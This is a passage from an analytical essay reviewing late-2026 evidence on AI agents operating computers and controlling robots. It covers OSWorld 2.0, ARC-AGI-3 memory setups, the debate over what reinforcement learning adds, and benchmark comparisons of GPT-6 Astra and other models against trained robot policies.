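Partial scores make the agents look more useful than they are. Claude Opus 5 earned about 60% of the points on the tasks it failed to finish, but an expense claim with 60% of the right entries may be less useful than no claim, because someone has to find the errors.

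The scores are also hard to compare. The leaderboard site Steel warns that the June and August releases use different tasks and grading, that OpenAI used only the offline tasks, and that Anthropic modified some tasks for one of its models. Steel's highest score for finished tasks is 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3, which scores 39.3% on Snorkel AI's list. The tasks imitate professional work, but a small team wrote about 90% of them after studying tutorials and trying the software, so the tasks may leave out things that only an accountant or an engineer would think of.

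Good agents often avoid the screen, which is a difficulty for the original proposal. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort in OSWorld 2.0 on writing code, calling other programs directly and editing files. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the mouse and keyboard. Avoiding the screen works well when the information is in a file and badly when a rule appears only on the page. People need buttons and menus because they can't easily read a program's files, but a language model often can. The useful part of the environment may therefore be the software, and the screen may be just one way to use it.

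### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract, turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Someone who opens an unfamiliar expenses website at least knows what an expense claim is, but a player of these games doesn't have that kind of help.

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, to find out how efficiently people learn the games. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among those who completed the level. Before September 2026, the models had done much worse than people. OpenAI lists scores of 7.8% for its GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

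ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model's results depended heavily on how it could remember things. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
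|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered when the model had the memory features, but the same model could fail most of the test without them. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also tests whether a model can judge what will be worth remembering. The setup with memory features measures the performance a customer using OpenAI's own software would get. Neither score is more correct than the other, although ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

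In the run at maximum effort with the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. The comparison is demanding because each level's median excludes people who gave up on it. But it measures how much experience a player needs, not how much thought. The games wait for each move, so Astra could reason for any length of time, and that run cost about $17,000. People received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. Universe's games ran in real time and would have penalised slow reasoning.

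Astra's notes are the best evidence of how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and what to do next. One game had mechanisms that grow and shrink, and Astra identified each by its colour number. Its plan at one point, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed changes to mechanisms 8 and 10 in order. Another note recorded the turn and the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

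This shorthand works as a small world model because it lets Astra predict what an action will do. People can read and check it, unlike V-JEPA 2's lists of numbers. In another experiment, Astra could also run code. It wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others for fights and for guards on patrol, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize reports that experiment separately because the human players had no such tools.

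The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it does not claim that Astra meets this definition. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The games are small and have fixed rules, an action in a given situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. Office work has none of these simplifying features, and Astra's 72.6% partial score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that they matter.

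### What practice adds to pretraining

Universe's agents and today's can be roughly compared because both could act through the same screen and keyboard. Universe's agents, which were not pretrained on text, learned through practice to play Pong well and press buttons, while today's pretrained agents can file at least some expense claims. The fixed datasets that Clark had played down turned out to supply most of what Universe's agents lacked. Computers and training methods also improved enormously in those years, but Karpathy's explanation fits what OpenAI saw at the time, when imitating people worked on web tasks that random exploration could not solve.

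Pretraining alone was not enough either. The models in the first OSWorld tests could explain how to use a spreadsheet but had trouble clicking on the right cell. Developers have since trained models on recordings of people using computers and let them practise with reinforcement learning. ByteDance reported in 2025 that its agent UI-TARS-2, after practising mostly in web browsing, also did better on desktop and phone tasks. This is real transfer, though only between tasks that involve a screen.

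Whether practice gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using old ones is a matter of dispute. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With a large number of attempts, the original models solved more problems. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

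1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Training that raises *p* from 2% to 50% is very useful, but the model could already find the solution. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reported an exception. After much longer training on a wider range of problems, a model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

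The distinction between new and old abilities is less clear for long tasks. Suppose a model picks the right action 90% of the time and one mistake ruins a task of 318 actions. It would need about 350 trillion attempts, on average, to finish once. If practice raises its reliability to 99.5%, it finishes one task in five. It can now do a job it effectively couldn't do before, though it may not have learned any new actions. This is a good reason to take Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience seriously, even if Yue and colleagues are right about short problems.

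None of this shows that practice on a screen improves thinking in general. *Play to Generalize* (2025) comes closest to the two-copies experiment. Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on simple games such as Snake, and it got better at mathematics questions that include pictures, although the training contained no mathematics. SIMA 2, by contrast, got worse at mathematics after learning to play 3D games.

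The result is encouraging, but training on Snake may have brought out an ability the model already had. The model belonged to the Qwen family. In another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a related Qwen model improved by 21 percentage points on a mathematics test when they rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct ones. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Repeating the Snake experiment with other families of models would help to show whether the same thing happened there.

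Astra must have learned the rules of each unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it, because nobody told it what they were. But it had already acquired the ability to learn rules so quickly before its first move. Training can't explain the 37-point difference between the best scores in the two setups, since both used the same model. So the memory features let Astra show ability that it hadn't shown in the standard setup.

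The source of that ability is harder to determine. OpenAI credits Astra to combined advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. Comparing Astra with the model straight after pretraining would be misleading, because the earlier model might fail simply by not answering in the required format. The two-copies experiment, in which one copy practises only on written problems and the other in software environments, would be more informative.

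## General-purpose language models in control of robots

The kind of language model that operates computer programs by specifying positions on a screen can also control a robot arm by specifying positions in a room, provided ordinary software converts each position into joint movements. Robot models such as RT-2 also started from a language model, but they had to be trained on recordings of robots before they could control one. If a language model can control a robot without such recordings, it must have learned the ability from other data, and its performance would show how much physical skill a system can learn without a body.

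Early attempts relied heavily on other software. Google's SayCan, from 2022, used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but Williams explains that other software had to carry them out. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could later plot a gripper's path by itself, though separate models had to find the objects.

### Anthropic's tests in July

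Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, tested twelve language models from five developers on simulated robots, and some of them on a real four-legged one. They used four control methods, which left the models very different amounts of work:

| Control method | The model's job | Other software's job |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Choose the torque (twisting force) of each motor, or each small movement of a gripper | Little or nothing |
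| Code | Write a program that turns sensor readings into commands | Run the program at full speed |
| Reinforcement learning | Design the reward, the network and the training schedule | Train the new policy and run it |
| Pretrained policy | Give commands such as "forward" or "turn" | Coordinate the joints |

If a language model gets a robot through a maze using a pretrained policy for walking, the result is evidence that the model can navigate, but not that it can control the robot's movements at the level needed to walk.

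A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to stay upright. Even without writing out any reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model worked on its next command, so their results for legged robots show what the models could do if they were much faster. They didn't pause it for the robot arm, because an arm fixed to a table doesn't fall over between commands.

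Even with the pauses, no model got a humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. The models did better with a four-legged robot when they could write code. The best programs kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance.

The arm had to do kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the models received camera images and force readings from the gripper, but not the positions of the objects. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and several models completed none. Newer models more often reached and touched the right object before something went wrong.

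The models performed poorly partly because they could not determine where things were. When Berman and colleagues let Mythos Preview measure the distance to a point in the gripper camera's image by placing a cursor there, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading also helped every model that steered the four-legged robot. More time to reason made little difference to most models.

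Pretrained policies helped far more. For the arm, Berman and colleagues used MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), to propose each movement. The language model could accept the proposal, edit it or replace it. Every language model did much better than it had alone, but worse than MolmoAct did alone, because it overruled too many good proposals. People who check the work of a more accurate AI system also overrule it too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded, so they could also correct a policy that was wrong.

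In tests on the real four-legged robot, the models made some basic mistakes. The robot had a pretrained walking policy, but no model could guide it once around an office corridor. One model steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door. Another wrongly placed a rubbish bin safely off to one side and steered the robot into it, dragging the bin for a couple of metres.

### GPT-6 Astra

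OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and called it the world's best model for operating computers (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). It also proved much better than earlier language models at controlling robots. Within weeks it had used a robot arm that cost about $150 to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In a test on a real arm, it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 (机器之心, 2026, *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*).

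Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Astra controlled the robot like this:

1. It received the instruction, a written description of the task and its scoring stages, images from three cameras, and the current positions of the grippers and joints.
2. It named a target position for one or both grippers.
3. Ordinary software checked the target, planned a path to it and moved the arms.
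4. Astra received new images and a measurement of how far the gripper had ended up from the target, then chose again. It could do this up to 100 times.

Astra finished 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard, most of which are models trained on robot data. The best of these scored 19.34%. GPT-5.5 finished 0.88% with the same software, so the improvement must come from the model itself.

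Averages hide how different Astra was from the trained policies. These are some of the tasks on which they differed most:

| Task | Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Play a matching mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |

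Astra mostly won on tasks where the hard part was deciding what to do, and lost where the hard part was the movement. In the mahjong task, it could identify the tile that matched its opponent's, but it never completed the play in 50 attempts. While building a tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place as it reached for the next one.

The comparison slightly favours Astra because the trained policies didn't receive the written descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also ran some trials on real robots, where unsafe movements damaged equipment.

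Astra's overall success rate fell when Zhang and colleagues gave it one demonstration of a task in a different layout. By contrast, in a video described by 机器之心, Astra watched a recording of a person doing a new task and then did it on the first try, but one success doesn't show how often the method works.

### Why the scores vary so much

Other tests produced much higher scores. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent using Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. According to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that switching his laboratory's robot software to Astra had raised all its benchmark scores to about 99% overnight. The same model may score 99% on one benchmark and 22% on another because the tasks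 differ, as does the amount of help it gets from other software.

The interface can matter as much on a real robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells datasets. When Astra received camera images and chose the movements itself, it picked out the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had only a written description of the scene and a list of ready-made movements to choose from, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. Controlling the robot from images cost about $5 per attempt.

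Combining Astra with a trained policy can work better than using either alone. The Chinese robot maker Galbot tried this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). Astra corrected the targets and moved the gripper into a good starting position, and the policy π0.5 then took over. Together they succeeded 48% of the time on a selection of RoboDojo tasks and used about 12 million tokens per attempt, compared with nearly 23 million when Astra worked alone. Astra had trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand to turn or shift an object the hand was already holding.

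A comparison of four language models on *RoboColiseum*, a simulated test with 78 tasks, was published on October 20, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra were practically level, at 76.28% and 75.99%. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models easily beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four were worse than the specialised policy Paimon at general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

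In the same tests, Astra recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until someone told it to hold the handles. It could pick up a network cable but not plug it in. Without a record of its earlier actions, it failed two of four block-sorting layouts that it could otherwise complete, because it kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Memory also made a large difference to Astra's performance in ARC-AGI-3.

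### A humanoid that practises

In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on real robot arms in its laboratory. In November it moved on to a simulated Unitree G1, the same kind of humanoid that had defeated every model in Anthropic's study. It used the models as coding agents, which write and run programs, and let them learn from practice:

1. For each of ten tasks, the model has five practice episodes, each in a new scene.
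2. It keeps only the files it has written, such as notes and code. Its weights don't change.
3. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. The rooms, lighting and layout change, as do details such as the tune it has to play or the chess problem it has to solve.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to a goal every time. If the episodes were divided evenly among the ten tasks, those four would account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, leaving 21 in 60 attempts at the other six.

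Household chores were much harder. In a total of 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. A shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, while an abacus bead can only slide along its wire.

The improvement since July looks enormous, but it can't be measured by comparing the two studies, because they used different models, control methods and tasks (walking to a goal in one, getting up off the floor in the other).

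The practice episodes are particularly relevant to whether acting produces general ability. A model that writes down how far the robot can reach has learned something by acting, and can use it in a room it hasn't seen. But its ability to take useful notes comes from earlier training. The notes may also be useless for any other robot, and they would not help with an unrelated task such as a mathematics exam.

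### Playground's index

The evaluation company Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. The difference between two ratings gives the odds that one model will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

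odds = 10<sup>(difference / 400)</sup>

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Astra leads π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, by about 800 points, so it should outscore π0 about 100 times for every time it loses. This doesn't make Astra 100 times as reliable. A model can outscore another and still fail at most of its tasks, for example if it finishes 10% of them and the other finishes 2%.

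On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the top language model finishes about one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt takes three minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground projects that a model that succeeded nine times out of ten, at the same speed and cost per attempt, would need about three minutes and $12 per task, which would still be slow for clearing a table.

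For two years, the best policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks, with most of the increase coming from Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which arrived within eight days of each other. Progress has been particularly fast on precision tasks, Astra's main weakness in September. The best policy's odds on these tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress.

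Playground offers to evaluate robot developers' models, so it benefits if those developers think the field is moving quickly and want to know how their models compare. A trend of less than three months is also a poor basis for predicting the next year. The ranking is more convincing because it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Astra with trained policies.

### Agents that write the robot's program

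A language model can write the program that controls a robot instead of choosing every movement itself. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes Agentic Robotics, a method developed by Goldberg's group at Berkeley, in which coding agents assemble a program from reusable modules for tasks such as seeing objects, planning a grasp and moving the arm. The agents run the program in simulation, find the step that fails and change it. The finished program then controls the robot without waiting for a language model at every step.

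The agents can also build the simulator. In one experiment, a robot had to clean ink from a metal bar with a sponge. The researchers gave Astra a video of a robot doing this and let it use a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (2026), Astra took less than an hour to build a simulation that reproduced how the sponge deformed under pressure. Agents used the simulation to write and improve a program, and the real robot wiped the bar successfully.

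In another trial, the robot pushed the bar over. The simulation had the wrong weight for the metal bar, which nobody can reliably judge from a short video. This one accident with a physical robot revealed the error by providing information that the short video lacked. The researchers gave the agents a video of the failure so that the agents could correct the simulation and the program.

Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, has tried the approach in its customers' warehouses. Agents studied 500 events from normal operation and proposed three changes in about ten hours. Ambi tested all three for ten days. Two made the robots slower, and the third let each robot sort 4.2 more parcels an hour, so the company installed it on 30% of its American robots.

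The modules do some of the difficult work in advance. A study by researchers at Nvidia, Berkeley and elsewhere found that none of twelve leading models could write robot programs as reliable as people's in one attempt, and that even the best failed without human-designed building blocks. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* also reports that giving the models more computation narrowed the gap. Agentic Robotics is therefore better evidence that language models can do robot engineering than that they can control a body unaided.

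The wiping robot also poses a problem for LeCun's view that a machine needs a learned world model to plan its actions. The robot used a conventional physics engine, and Astra worked out what to put in the engine. A learned model might still be necessary for materials that engineers can't simulate well, such as laundry.

### Whether the models had robot training

The simplest explanation for these results is that general ability transfers to controlling robots. A model that can understand pictures, reason about space and write programs has most of what it needs to move a block into a bowl. Playground's data partly support this explanation. Across 21 language models, those better at programming were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

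OpenAI apparently believes in this kind of transfer. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that at the start of the year the company's researchers expected to make progress in robotics by building on models such as its video generator Sora. Then they found that its general-purpose models could control robots directly, and in November the company confirmed that it had moved its robotics researchers to other teams. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took this as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, which would be a reason to merge teams even if it didn't believe in this transfer.

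But the models may have had more practice with robots than it seems. Playground noticed that the newest leaders are much better with robots than their programming skill would predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above the trend set by models released before October, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points above it, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close to the trend. By Playground's formula, Astra's odds of outscoring a rival are about nine times what its programming scores imply, and Fable's are about three times. Accounting for general intelligence scores barely changes these gaps.

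Playground believes that some developers are now training their models specifically to control robots, but concedes that public results can't establish where the extra skill comes from. It could also come from training on spatial tasks that don't involve robots. OpenAI promoted the first Astra partly for its ability to build 3D models of houses and car transmissions, and placing a gripper in a room may draw on the same skill as placing a part in a design program. Programming tests wouldn't measure that skill. If this explanation is right, practice on a computer made the model better at controlling a robot body, which would be a more interesting kind of transfer than any the robot models have shown.

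The gap is also weak evidence about the version of Astra that surprised roboticists in September, because that version came out before October, in the period used to set the trend. Playground's evidence for special training mainly concerns whatever OpenAI and Anthropic changed afterwards.

Claims that a model had no robotics training can mislead. Berman and colleagues described what a chat model with "no robotics training" could do, but they were writing in July, before Fable 5.2 existed. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that his company had done no training before GPT-6 Astra used one of its robots to change paints and wash brushes. He cannot vouch for what OpenAI did before releasing the model, and OpenAI had had a robotics team since 2024 that could have supplied robot data.

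All large language models are also trained on text about robots, probably including robotics textbooks, robot software and discussions of why grippers drop things. Berman and colleagues worried that models might remember classic exercises such as balancing a pendulum, which appear often in training data, so they invented a pinball game in which the model keeps a ball in the air with flippers. Newer models were hardly better than older ones on their first attempts at such tasks, but they learned much more from their failures when they controlled the flippers with programs. That looks more like a general ability to learn than memory of a similar exercise.

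General ability probably accounts for most of Astra's leap in September, since it did best on tasks that needed arithmetic, language or spatial reasoning. The further jump in November probably came partly from training on robots or on closely related spatial tasks.

### What slow control leaves out

These successes may also avoid the hard part of Moravec's paradox, because much of an animal's skill at moving is fast, continuous adjustment. An animal that slips has a fraction of a second to recover. Astra has to stop for several seconds to choose its next movement, so a roboticist quoted by Williams called it "not very useful" for now. When someone had Astra directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds, according to 机器之心.

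Slowness is only part of the problem. An arm can hold still while a model thinks, but the models in Anthropic's study still failed at least 94% of the time when they controlled one directly. Inserting a tube into a rack doesn't require quick reactions either, but Astra never managed it in RoboDojo. Faster chips alone wouldn't be enough, because these tasks depend on knowing exactly where objects are and what will happen when they touch.

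Some of what Astra does is hard by Moravec's standards. The robots of the early 1970s had as much trouble seeing blocks as picking them up. A language model that finds a block from camera images and drops it into a bowl 19 times out of 20 has overcome much of the perception problem in Moravec's paradox. Most of the remaining difficulty is in controlling contact and force and in reacting quickly.

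Models can also compensate for their slowness by writing a program that reacts at full speed, as they did to balance Anthropic's four-legged robot. People do something similar when they practise a movement until they no longer have to think about it. Writing a program in advance works best if the model can foresee what the program will need to handle. If a wet plate starts to slip in an unexpected direction, for example, the robot needs a reaction that nobody has programmed.

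A model of Astra's size can't run on the robot itself, so a lost internet connection would leave the robot without its controller unless it had a smaller model on board. Russ Tedrake of MIT, whom O'Shei cites, points out that companies with robots in factories collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce. Even if general models become the best starting point, specialised robot companies may still have something useful to add.

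### Disclosures and experiments that would help

Developers could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many hours of teleoperation, simulated robot practice and first-person video they used in training, and whether reinforcement learning included any robot tasks. They could also publish the model's RoboDojo scores from before and after reinforcement learning. If GPT-6.2 Astra was already nearly as good before it was trained on any robot data, general ability would be the better explanation.

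A developer could also run the two-copies experiment with robot data. Comparing the copies on robot tasks would show how much of the skill came from that data, and comparing them on mathematics, programming and planning would show whether the data also improved the model's other abilities. None of the studies of Astra or its successors measured this.

Outside researchers can't run that experiment, but they can test the model on a strange robot they build themselves. It might have an elbow that bends sideways, a wrist camera that shows the scene upside down and an unusually shaped gripper. A model that had mainly learned to operate common robots such as the G1 should do much worse with it, at least at first, while one that relied on general spatial reasoning should work out the new body within a few attempts. Success wouldn't be decisive, because varied robot training can also teach a model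 to handle new bodies, as π0.7's folding suggests.

Researchers could measure how much the pauses between commands matter by running the same tasks with the simulator stopped during the pauses and then with it running. The models should place a block about equally well in both conditions, but should be much worse at catching one when the simulator keeps running. Repeating the comparison with programs the model writes in advance would show how much they reduce the difference.

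Researchers could easily use Artificial Analysis's practice episodes to test how general a model's lessons are. After a model has practised with the piano and the dishwasher, they could give its notes to a fresh copy controlling a different robot. If the notes helped, the model would have learned something about acting in the physical world that wasn't specific to one body.
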